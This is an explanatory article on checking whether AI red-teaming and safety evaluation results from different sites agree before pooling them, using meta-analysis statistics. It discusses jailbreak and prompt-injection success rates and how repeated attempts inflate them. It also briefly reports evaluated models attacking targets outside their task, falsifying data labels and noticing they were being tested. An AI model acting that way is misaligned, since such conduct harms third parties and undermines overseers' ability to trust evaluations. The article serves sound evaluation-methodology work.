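# Testing whether AI safety evaluation results agree across independent sites before pooling them

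## Why several evaluations of one model might be combined

The company that built an AI model, government institutes and outside firms often all test it for unsafe behaviour, and each reports its own result. Pooling combines these results into one estimate, which is usually more precise than any single result. But the meaning of the pooled estimate is clear only if the organisations all measured the same thing. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a drug trial runs in many hospitals, or when many separate trials study one drug. They use tests of homogeneity to check whether results differ by more than chance would explain, and they have long argued about how much such a test can justify.

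### Three sites and one decision

Suppose that three organisations red-team the same model, meaning that they deliberately try to make it do something its developer tried to prevent, in this case write working malware. Each organisation is a site, like a hospital in a clinical trial. After each attempt, a judge decides whether the model's response is unsafe. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort responses into categories) or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge decides produced an unsafe response, though some sites count harmful goals instead of single attempts.

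| Site | Attempts | Successes | Attack success rate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40 | 10% | 1.5 points | 7.1% to 12.9% |
| B | 200 | 30 | 15% | 2.5 points | 10.1% to 19.9% |
| C | 100 | 20 | 20% | 4.0 points | 12.2% to 27.8% |

An official has to decide whether to allow the model's general release. The official has set a limit of 15% on the attack success rate and would like one number to compare with that limit.

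The last two columns of the table show how much each site's result could vary by chance. If site A repeated its exercise with fresh prompts of the same kind, it would probably not get exactly 40 successes again. Sampling error is the difference between a site's result and the value it would reach with unlimited data from the same procedure. Nobody can observe this difference directly, but its typical size, the standard error, can be estimated. For a rate p from n independent attempts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for site A gives √(0.1 × 0.9/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the result. If a site repeated its exercise many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the value it was estimating.

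These intervals account only for sampling error. If a judge misses half of the unsafe responses, a large number of attempts will give a very narrow interval around half the true rate.

At least three methods would give the official a single number. The plain average of the three rates is 15%, exactly on the limit. Pooling all 700 attempts gives 90 successes, or 12.9%. The usual method in medical statistics is a weighted average in which each site's weight is one divided by its squared standard error, so that more precise results count for more. This gives 12.1%, with a confidence interval from 9.7% to 14.5%. Site A made 57% of the attempts but gets 67% of the weight, because its low rate also makes its standard error smaller. The model passes by the weighted average, with the whole interval under the limit, but fails by site C's result alone.

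### What pooling gains and what it hides

Combining the results gives a more precise estimate. The weighted average has a standard error of 1.2 points, against 1.5 at site A and 4.0 at site C. The gain over site A is modest, and an official who trusted site A completely would not need the other two for precision. Combining results matters more when failures are rare, as are many of the AI behaviours that worry regulators most. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chapter 10* of the Cochrane Handbook, a manual for people who review medical trials, that single studies are usually too small to detect differences in rare outcomes, and that combining many of them may be the only way to get reliable evidence.

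The other gain is a wider range of testers. Red-teaming depends on skill and imagination, and one team may routinely use a method of attack that never occurs to another. Drug regulators make a similar case for running a trial in many places. ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), a guideline for regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States, gives two main reasons. With more centres, a trial can recruit enough patients in a reasonable time, and a broader range of patients, doctors and settings gives a better basis for generalising the findings.

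Sites that share prompts, tools and judges produce results that are easier to pool, but they also share blind spots. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) warns that avoiding all duplication between government AI safety institutes could lead to a research "monoculture". On that view, several institutes should scrutinise some results and methods, even if that means doing some work twice.

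Pooling can hide the reasons that sites' results differ. In the invented case, the pooled figure of 12.1% is below the results of both B and C, and its interval excludes both. Site C may have better attackers, its judge may count a half-finished program as malware when site A's judge does not, or the developer may have given C an earlier version of the model. The pooled figure would be the same in all three cases, but the official should respond differently to each. If C has better attackers, A's rate understates what a capable criminal could do, and the official should give C more attention than its small sample alone would justify. If C's judge counts half-finished programs, the two sites disagree about a definition and possibly about nothing else. If C had an earlier version, its result may have no bearing on the model up for release.

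### Meta-analysis, multicentre trials and homogeneity

The methods for dealing with this come from two kinds of medical research. One is meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from separate studies. As Deeks and colleagues describe it, the analyst first computes the same summary statistic for every study, such as the ratio of the risk with a drug to the risk without it, and then takes a weighted average of the results. The analyst has to take the existing studies as they are. Their chapter opens with a section headed "Do not start here!" because a pooled result can mislead badly if researchers have not first settled the question, chosen the studies and assessed the risk of bias.

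A multicentre trial is one study run at many hospitals under a shared written plan, called a protocol. Its organisers can work in advance to make the centres' results comparable. ICH recommends standardising procedures as completely as possible, through meetings of investigators, training before the trial and monitoring during it. One reason is that the usual calculation of how many patients a trial needs assumes that the treatment differences seen at the centres are "unbiased estimates of the same quantity". ICH warns that if organisers neglect these precautions and doubts arise about homogeneity, the trial may in severe cases no longer count as convincing evidence for the drug.

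A site's underlying value is the result it would find with unlimited data. Results are homogeneous when the sites' underlying values are equal and heterogeneous when they differ. Results that lie further apart than sampling error explains are a sign of heterogeneity. A formal test summarizes the comparison in a statistic called Q, but looking at the intervals is a reasonable start. The intervals for sites A and C overlap only between 12.2% and 12.9%, and Deeks and colleagues treat poor overlap as a general indication of heterogeneity.

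Results may vary between studies because the studies differ in their patients, treatments and outcomes, or because they differ in their design and measurement tools. If design or measurement is responsible, the studies are probably not all estimating the same quantity, but this doesn't mean the drug works better in one place than in another. Similarly, if sites A and C design their evaluations or measure behavior differently, their underlying values could be very different even though the AI model behaves identically at both.

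Most evaluations of AI models resemble the separate studies in a meta-analysis more than the centres of a single trial. Apart from a few joint exercises by government institutes, each site writes its own prompts, builds its own tools and chooses its own judge. AI results are also often more exposed to differences between sites than medical results are. ICH expects centres to agree on the difference between two treatments given at the same hospital, and anything peculiar to that hospital affects both treatments. AI evaluators often report a rate without a comparison, so nothing offsets the peculiarities of their site.

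### Who tests a frontier model today

Developers test their own models and publish the results in a system card, a safety document that accompanies a release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), independent evaluators, and red-teaming firms that work with the developer also test some models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release.

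Access to models depends on politics as well as on companies. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the UK institute before release but has since reversed that request, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). More sites will be added, as six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 4 December in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

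OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example of how a developer presents results from many testers. OpenAI lists them side by side, with a separate subsection for each named outside evaluator. A selection:

| Evaluator | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (developer) | Hidden malicious instructions that the model resisted, averaged per query | 99.79% |
| Gray Swan (red-teaming firm) | Estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts with such instructions succeeds | 8.5% |
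| UK AISI (government institute) | Simulated runs in which the model attacked targets outside its assigned task | 60 of 499 |
| Apollo Research (independent evaluator) | Simulated research tasks in which the model falsified data labels | 17 of 10,000 |
| SecureBio (biosecurity nonprofit) | Requests marked for refusal that the model, with safeguards, refused | 82.9% |
| Irregular (security lab) | Hacking challenges that the model solved | 86 of 226 |

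The numbers in this column can't be sensibly averaged. Some rows describe what the model tends to do and others what it can do, and a high number is good in some rows and bad in others. The sites also tested different configurations. Gray Swan's had safeguards switched on, while SecureBio's work included a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals. Listing most of the results separately is therefore the right choice.

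The sites' tests are similar enough to compare in two places. In one, OpenAI and Gray Swan both tested prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. OpenAI's score of 99.79% means that 0.21% of attacks succeeded, so Gray Swan's 8.5% success rate looks forty times worse. But Gray Swan's figure allows 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3.1% of the time. Adjusting for attempts in this way would reduce the gap from about fortyfold to less than threefold. The rest could come from Gray Swan's choice of attacks or from the version of the model.

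The other case is SecureBio's test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which both OpenAI and SecureBio ran. OpenAI reports 55.78% correct, or 63.11% if every refusal counts as correct. SecureBio, which excludes refused questions, reports 57.8%. OpenAI's two figures imply that the model refused about 7.3% of the questions (assuming that the lower figure marks refusals as wrong), so OpenAI's score would be about 60.2% under SecureBio's rule. The sites then differ by 2.4 points, about a third of the 7.3 points by which the rule for refusals alone can change OpenAI's score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared developers' reports with a list of reporting criteria, found that different developers sometimes report even the same benchmark differently.

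A single site can also produce very different rates for one model. UK AISI placed GPT-6 Astra in simulations of hard cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When UK AISI reworded the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The standard error of the first figure is about 1.5 points, so chance accounts for almost none of the drop. Two institutes using these different wordings would have published accurate rates thirty times apart for the same model.

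Anyone pooling such results first needs to check for duplicates. Irregular's result of 86 out of 226 appears in both the system card and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, so a reviewer who gathered both documents would have the same result twice. OpenAI already pools results in a sense, by reporting jointly that none of four private red-teaming organisations identified a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards) that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But it does not give the number of attempts alongside this finding, and zero successes in fifty attempts is much weaker evidence than zero in fifty thousand.

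Apollo Research's rate of 17 in 10,000 has a tiny standard error, so any method that weights results by precision would give it most of the weight. But Apollo believes that its low rates are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The standard error does not reflect that testing lasted three days, or that the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one.

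## Checking that every site measured the same quantity

The three invented sites all report an attack success rate, unlike the mixture in OpenAI's system card, but they could still count attempts differently. Suppose site C's 100 "attempts" were 100 harmful goals with two tries at each, while site A made one try at each goal. If every try has a 10% chance of success, A should find about 10% and C about 19%, because the chance of failing twice is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. C's 20% would then be roughly consistent with A's result. A homogeneity test would still treat the gap as disagreement, because it uses only the rates and their standard errors.

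Sites that measured different quantities can also get matching results, which is harder to notice. One site could reach 15% with a single strong attempt at each goal, and another with fifty weak attempts that each have about a 0.32% chance of success. The test would show perfect agreement, but an attacker who could make fifty strong attempts would probably do far better than 15%.

Before comparing results, evaluators have to check that the sites measured the same quantity. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of attack success rates often compare different quantities. In their medical example, researchers compare three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. Nobody would accept the conclusion, even if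 the trial were huge and the difference statistically significant.

### The parts of the estimand

For the malware example, a full definition might be the share of requests on an agreed list for which the released model, with its usual safeguards, writes a working program when a tester with an ordinary customer account makes one attempt at each. Changing any part of that definition can change the rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that harm rates in general depend on the model and also on how testers try to bring out the harm, how they score responses, what threat they have in mind and how they sample.

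The model's version and safeguards can greatly affect results. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic also reports prompt-injection tests of the older Claude Opus 4.8 working in a web browser. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.08% with the company's strongest set of safeguards. The system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, can also make a large difference. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the model responded appropriately in long conversations about suicide and self-harm 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time on the claude.ai website, which has one. An outside site may not know which configuration it has tested. For example, when Anthropic ran a prompt-injection benchmark on other companies' models, it used their public versions, which may or may not have had extra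 safeguards.

Sites can measure different compliance rates just because their mixes of harmful goals differ. Suppose that a model complies with 25% of requests for simple malware and 5% of requests for advanced malware at every site. If three quarters of site A's requests are for advanced malware, A will measure a rate of 10%. If three quarters of site C's requests are for simple malware, C will measure 20%. These are the rates in the invented table, though the model behaved identically at both sites. In practice, the goals often differ in kind as well as difficulty. AIS's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. Anthropic's coding test of the same model used 40 scenarios, all about hidden instructions. Both tests produce attack success rates for Opus 4.8, but a low rate in one would be weak evidence of a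 low rate in the other.

Sites also need to agree on what counts as success, such as whether a half-finished program does. If one site counts borderline responses as harmful and another does not, the first will measure a higher rate of harm for the same model. Whether the judge applies the agreed definition correctly is a separate problem with its own remedies.

The definition of the measured quantity should also include the testers' access and resources. Testers who can see the model's internal workings for a week are running a different test from testers who have a customer account for an afternoon. It also matters whether testers developed their attacks on the same model or goals that they used for the final score. The benchmark Anthropic used to compare companies' models contains 1,130 attacks from an earlier competition, selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic warns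 that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the rest, because contestants had attacked that model in the competition.

Finally, each site needs a rule for turning attempts into a success rate. Suppose a tester tries three methods on four goals. The first method works on goal 1, the second on goals 1 and 2, and the third on goal 3. Four of the twelve attempts succeed, which is 33%. The best single method works on two of the four goals, or 50%. Three of the four goals, or 75%, can be achieved by at least one method. Red-teamers call all three figures attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often leave the rule ambiguous and omit the calculation from their published code.

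The rule for counting successes can reverse the apparent effect of a safeguard. In Anthropic's coding test, an extra safeguard for Claude Mythos 5 lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but a site that counted attempts could truthfully report that the safeguard helped slightly, while another that counted scenarios reported harm.

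### One attempt against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the estimands, and measurement validity means that each reported rate accurately measures its estimand.

Their main example of incoherence comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who compared a new attack method with an established one on Llama 2, Meta's openly available model. The new method had a success rate of 89% and the old one 31%. But the researchers collected only one response to each harmful prompt for the old method, and 392 for the new one. They then used an automatic scorer to pick the most promising of the 392, and counted the prompt as a success if the judge called that response harmful.

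The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate when attempts are independent. If each has probability p of success, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, the same model produces at least one success 1% of the time in one attempt, about 39.5% of the time in 50 attempts (1 − 0.99^50), and about 98% of the time in 392. So the gap between 89% and 31% does not establish that the new method was better, though it may have been. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would give the old method 392 tries as well.

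They also tested how often repetition alone would produce a harmful response. Using 160 prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues (2024), they asked a smaller version of Llama 2 for 50 responses to each prompt, without any attack method. At least one response was judged harmful for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, also with about 50 attempts. The judges were not identical, so the 5-point difference means little, but much of the attack's apparent effectiveness could have come from repeated attempts.

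### Why attempt limits cannot simply be converted

It is tempting to use the formula to put every site on the same number of attempts. The trouble is that p usually differs from goal to goal. The correct rate for k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the goals, each with its own p, and the average value of p is not enough to work that out. Here are three models tested on 100 goals:

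| Chance of success per attempt | Rate with one attempt | Rate with 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every goal | 1% | 39.5% |
| 10% on ten goals, zero on the rest | 1% | 9.9% |
| 100% on one goal, zero on the rest | 1% | 1% |

A site that made one attempt at each goal would expect the same result from all three. If attempts are independent, the success rate over several attempts is at least the one-attempt rate and at most the rate given by the simple formula. The 3.1% worked out earlier for OpenAI's prompt-injection result at 15 attempts is therefore an upper limit. If the chance of success varied between attacks, the rate could be as low as 0.21%, and the gap with Gray Swan's result would still be fortyfold.

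Real models depart from the simple formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a Gray Swan benchmark in which attackers beat the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula would predict 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some attacks or scenarios must have been much harder for the attacker than others.

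Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 are an even clearer case because the average rates nearly match. With 200 attempts at each scenario, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding tests and 0.54% in tests where the model operated a computer. The simple formula predicts at least one success in about two thirds of the scenarios in each test. Attackers succeeded in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios but only 1 of the 14 computer scenarios. That one scenario accounted for all of the roughly 15 successes in the computer test.

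The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack method ranks higher. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found one attack method that did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. So a site that allows one attempt and a site that allows fifteen could disagree about which threat is worse, even if neither made a mistake.

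### When the prompts are not harmful

Sites could agree on every part of the estimand and still measure it badly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts, which were supposed to request things that AI companies' policies forbid. Before any attack, the models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Those rates could reflect very unsafe models or prompts that don't request anything forbidden. For example, one prompt in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which violates no reasonable reading of those policies.

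The political category has a similar problem. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, and took this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten prompts with the policy that was probably in force at the time. They found one prompt where complying would clearly violate the policy, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly allowed. Many of the prompts ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden, and a model that answers "yes" has not yet done it. Other readers might classify some of the borderline prompts differently, which is a reason not to count them all as harmful.

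A few bad prompts can greatly distort a low rate. If 20% of a site's prompts are harmless and the model rightly answers them all, a true rate of 10% on the rest becomes a measured rate of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 28%. Site A would then fail the official's 15% limit instead of passing it. A homogeneity test might not detect the problem, because prompt lists circulate publicly and two sites that used the same bad list would get similar wrong rates.

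### How similar is similar enough

In the Cochrane Handbook, Deeks and colleagues set out a mandatory rule that reviewers should combine studies only if the participants, treatments, comparisons and outcomes are similar enough for the answer to be clinically meaningful. Some statisticians argue that, because studies always vary in their patients and methods, some heterogeneity is inevitable whether or not a test can detect it. The same is true of AI evaluations, so if pooling required identical sites, nobody could pool results.

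But the rule requires similarity only in ways that matter to the question being asked. Deeks and colleagues point out that the result of combining apples and oranges is meaningless to someone who cares about apples, but may be useful to someone with a question about fruit. Similarly, an official has good reason to include sites that use different attacks when asking how the model holds up against many kinds of attacker, but not when asking about one particular attack.

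Sites don't need identical procedures to measure the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing for toxic language in Canada, where evaluators need different prompts in English and French but one definition of toxicity. Using the same procedure also doesn't guarantee that the quantity stays the same. If a benchmark's questions end up in the training data for a new version of a model, a site that repeats the benchmark on that version will no longer be measuring what it measured before.

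Asking a broader question does not justify pooling every set of mismatched results. In the example with p = 1% on every goal, averaging the one-attempt rate of 1% with the fifty-attempt rate of 39.5% gives about 20%. That is roughly the rate for an attacker who tries 22 times, and it is hard to see why an official would want it. It is best to write down the intended estimand before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find a difference in method that justifies excluding an inconvenient site.

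### What a site should disclose

None of this checking is possible if sites publish only a rate. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, covers whether the tested version differs from the released one, what restrictions applied to access and publication, and whether evaluators ran tests that they did not report. When *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, requires a report to "state whether" a condition was met, the report must confirm it, deny it, or give details that make the answer clear. Sites should likewise report whether safeguards were on, so that readers don't have to guess.

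For pooling attack success rates, a reasonable checklist would be:

| What the site should disclose | Can logs repair a mismatch? |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and system prompt, and any difference from the released model | No, a site must rerun the test |
| Which safeguards were on | No, a site must rerun the test |
| The harmful goals, their categories and the policy that each would violate | Yes, by dropping invalid prompts or reweighting categories that both sites covered |
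| The definition of success, with borderline examples, and the judge | Yes, if the site saved full responses that a common judge can score |
| The testers' access, tools, expertise and time | No |
| Whether testers developed attacks on the same model or goals used for the score | Only if they kept some goals aside for a separate score |
| The attempt limit, the stopping rule and the rule for counting a success | Usually, if the log records every attempt at every goal |
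| Tests that the site ran but did not report, and any limits on publication | Only if the site releases the missing results |

Some of this information, such as working prompts for malware, would be dangerous to publish. A site could give the detailed logs privately to whoever does the pooling and publish the rest.

Differences in the mix of goals are fairly easy to correct. In the malware example, the logs at both sites would show 25% for simple malware and 5% for advanced malware. Giving the two categories equal weight produces 15% at each site. This works only if both sites tested both kinds of request in reasonable numbers.

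A high attempt limit is also easy to reduce. If one site made 50 attempts at each goal and another made 10, the analyst can count successes among the first 10 at both. This could be slightly unfair to testers who planned for 50 and spent their early attempts exploring, but it's much better than comparing the original rates.

Going from a low limit to a high one requires a statistical model. Feng and colleagues count the successes on each prompt and use them to estimate how the chances vary between prompts, assuming that they follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If R(n) is the success rate with n attempts, their preferred estimate for a larger number N is:

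R(N) = 1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n/N)^α

The number α comes from how the chance of success varies between prompts, and a low α means that many prompts have almost no chance of success. Suppose a site finds a success rate of 50% with 100 attempts. The formula predicts a rate of 80% for 1,000 attempts if α = 0.4, but only 60% if α = 0.1. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

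That is accurate enough to be useful, but α depends on the prompts, the attack, the model and the judge, so an analyst can't use one site's α for another site that published only its overall rate. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it may underestimate the success of human testers, who learn from each failure.

Most of these repairs need detail that few published evaluations include. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because reanalysing existing logs was not enough.

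## How the homogeneity test is calculated

When the sites have measured the same quantity, the next step is to check whether their results differ by more than sampling error would explain. The usual test sums the squared differences between each site's result and the pooled mean, giving more weight to more precise results, and compares the total with what sampling error alone would produce. A classic source for the test is Cochran's *The combination of estimates from different experiments* (1954). Cochran notes that combining estimates is often troublesome, particularly when they come from "different workers using different procedures", but the paper deals with a simpler case, in which the procedures are uniform enough for every experiment to estimate the same quantity.

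### Three institutes and one maths test

The example below uses results from a pilot exercise in November 2024, in which government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024) reports the results. One of the tests was GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, which measures a capability rather than unsafe behaviour. The arithmetic is the same for an attack success rate. The institutes thought that the benchmark was probably too easy to separate good models, but they wanted to practise testing together.

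Singapore's first result was 89.9% correct, compared with 94.8% (±0.6 points) for the UK and 96.4% (±0.5 points) for the US.

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025). For that many problems, the standard error formula for a rate gives 0.61 points for the UK and 0.51 for the US, which match the published margins. So the margins are standard errors, and 95% confidence intervals would be about twice as wide. Singapore published no margin, but the formula gives 0.83 points for its rate.

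### From percentages to Q

The pooled mean is the same weighted average as before. Singapore's weight, w, is 1/0.83², or about 1.45. In symbols:

pooled mean = Σwy / Σw

where y is a site's result and Σ means "add up over all sites". For the three institutes this comes to 94.67%. Q is then:

Q = Σw(y − pooled mean)²

| Institute | Result (y) | Standard error | Weight (w) | Distance from pooled mean | Contribution to Q |
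|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 0.83 points | 1.45 | −4.77 points | 33.0 |
| UK | 94.8% | 0.61 points | 2.68 | +0.13 points | 0.05 |
| US | 96.4% | 0.51 points | 3.80 | +1.73 points | 11.4 |

The contributions add up to about 44.5. Singapore has the smallest weight but accounts for three quarters of the total, because its result is so far from the mean.

Whether 44.5 is large depends on what Q would be if all three institutes had the same underlying value. Each result would then typically miss that value by about one standard error. The distance divided by the standard error, then squared, would average 1, so the total for three sites would be about 3. But Q uses distances from the pooled mean, which is calculated from the same results and so lies closer to them than the true value does. This reduces the expected total by 1, to 2. With k sites, Q should average k − 1, which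 statisticians call the degrees of freedom.

Q varies by chance around that average, roughly following a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The p-value is the probability of a Q at least as large as the observed one if the sites' underlying values are equal. With three sites, it is e^(−Q/2), so a Q of 4.6 gives p = 0.10 and a Q of 6.0 gives p = 0.05. The institutes' Q of 44.5 gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so chance is not a believable explanation for the differences between sites.

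The chi-squared curve is exact only if the results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the analyst knows the true standard errors. In practice, the analyst has to estimate them from the data. *Testing for Homogeneity in Meta-Analysis I. The One Parameter Case* (Kulinskaya, Dollinger and Bjørkestøl, 2009) explains that Cochran saw in 1937 that samples of moderate size need a correction. The test also treats the results as independent, though the three institutes used the same questions. Neither problem could plausibly make a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ unremarkable, but both matter more when Q is close to a cut-off.

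### The ordinary chi-squared test and the other Q

Many introductory statistics courses teach a chi-squared test for comparing proportions. It is almost the same test as Q. The difference is that Q uses each site's own rate to estimate that site's sampling error, while the ordinary test uses one overall rate for all of them:

X² = Σn(p − p̄)² / (p̄(1 − p̄))

Here n is a site's number of attempts, p is its success rate, and p̄ is total successes divided by total attempts across all sites. For the institutes' first results, X² is 51.3 and Q is 44.5, both with two degrees of freedom.

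For single rates, the ordinary test has an advantage over Q, which gives extra weight to results near 0% or 100% because their estimated standard errors are small. The US result gets 2.6 times the weight of Singapore's, even though both institutes asked the same number of questions. If a site finds no successes, its estimated standard error is zero and its weight is infinite, so Q can't be calculated without an adjustment. The ordinary test still works as long as at least one site finds a success. But Q works for any result with a standard error, including the difference that a safeguard makes.

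The choice of standard errors can change the result of the test. In *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials*, DerSimonian and Laird (1986) reanalysed eight published medical reviews, one of which pooled eight trials of the ulcer drug cimetidine. With each trial's own standard error, Q was 15.2 on seven degrees of freedom, which is evidence of heterogeneity. When they gave every trial the same average standard error, and so equal weight, Q fell to 7.9, about what chance would produce. They thought equal weights may be unsuitable when trials differ greatly in size or in their underlying rates.

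Cochran also devised a different test called Q, for matched yes/no data, where several methods or observers each give a result for the same items. The pilot has this structure, since three institutes marked answers to the same questions as right or wrong. But this test needs the result for every item, and the institutes published only overall percentages, so an outsider can't calculate it.

### What the shared logs revealed

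All three institutes had put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. The US and Singapore had used the same eight examples. To find out why their results still differed by more than five points, they shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes attributes the gap to differences in output parsing and in the limits on how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model could write.

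Parsing is the step in which a program finds the final answer in the model's text. A model that reasons step by step may write several numbers before its answer, and a program that expects the answer in one exact form can mark a correct response wrong. To address this, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses a version of GSM8K with better parsing rules and applies both a strict and a flexible method of finding the answer. If the token limit is too low, the model runs out of space before it reaches an answer, so the program has no final answer to find.

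After the institutes debugged the code, Singapore's result rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. That is 83 more correct answers out of 1,319, though the model's ability at maths had not changed. This is a good example of why Deeks and colleagues put checking the data first in the Cochrane Handbook's list of strategies for dealing with heterogeneity.

The same calculation with the corrected figure gives a pooled mean of 95.9% and a Q of 4.5:

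| Institute | Result | Weight | Distance from pooled mean | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% | 3.61 | +0.30 points | 0.3 |
| UK | 94.8% | 2.68 | −1.10 points | 3.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 3.80 | +0.50 points | 0.9 |

The p-value is now about 0.10. If the institutes' underlying values were equal, chance would produce a spread at least this wide about one time in ten. Most of the remaining spread comes from the UK institute, which seems to have used different worked examples from the other two. Either that difference or chance could explain its lower score.

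Because the test often misses real differences when there are few sites, some reviewers take p < 0.10 as a sign of heterogeneity instead of the usual p < 0.05. For the corrected results, the conclusion at the 0.10 cut-off depends on the choice of test, since Q gives p = 0.105 and the ordinary chi-squared test gives p = 0.083. It also depends on how the published percentages were rounded, because they fit either 1,250 or 1,251 correct answers for the UK and either 1,271 or 1,272 for the US. Across these counts, the p-value from Q ranges from 0.09 to 0.13.

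Q would have been 44.5 whatever the cause of the original gap, so the institutes needed the logs to find it.

### Measuring heterogeneity with τ² and I²

A p-value depends on both the size of the disagreement and the amount of data, so it is a poor guide to how much the sites differ. DerSimonian and Laird proposed estimating the variation between sites directly. In their model, each site has its own underlying value, and these values vary around a mean with variance τ². Each observed result is the site's underlying value plus sampling error.

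If τ² is above zero, Q will on average be larger than k − 1, by an amount that depends on τ² and the weights. Setting the observed Q equal to its expected value and solving for τ² gives:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

If the answer is negative, the estimate is set to zero. For the institutes' first results, the denominator is 4.94, so τ² is (44.5 − 2)/4.94, or about 8.6. Its square root, τ, is 2.9 percentage points. For the corrected results, τ is 0.6 points.

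τ is in the same units as the results, which makes it easy to interpret. If sites' underlying values follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one τ of the mean. The estimate depends on the formula, though, and statisticians now prefer some newer ones. One alternative, which Paule and Mandel developed in 1982, was designed for combining measurements from different laboratories, Kacker notes in *Combining Information from Independent Similar Studies Using Random Effect Model*. It gives a τ of 3.3 points for the institutes' first results, instead of 2.9.

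DerSimonian and Laird warned that τ² covers both real variation in a treatment's effect and bias in the individual studies. In the pilot, most of the original 2.9 points came from testing errors. An analyst who pooled the first results with a random-effects model would have treated a parsing problem as natural variation between institutes.

I² is the other common measure. Higgins and Thompson introduced it in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis* (2002) because Q depends on the number of studies and τ² depends on the units. I² is the estimated percentage of the variation between results that is not sampling error:

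I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q × 100%

Again, a negative answer counts as zero. The institutes' first results give (44.5 − 2)/44.5, or about 96%, and the corrected results give 56%.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 44.5 | 4.5 |
| p-value | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.10 |
| I² | 96% | 56% |
| τ | 2.9 points | 0.6 points |

The attack success rates at the official's three red-teaming sites, 10%, 15% and 20%, give a Q of 7.2, a p-value of 0.03, an I² of 72% and a τ of 4.0 points. This is reasonable evidence that the sites' underlying rates differ, and a τ of 4 points is large when the limit for release is 15%.

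### Why I² is not an amount of disagreement

The official's sites have a lower I² than the institutes' first results (72% versus 96%) but a higher τ (4.0 points versus 2.9). I² is lower because the official's sites made fewer attempts, so sampling error accounts for a larger share of the variation between them.

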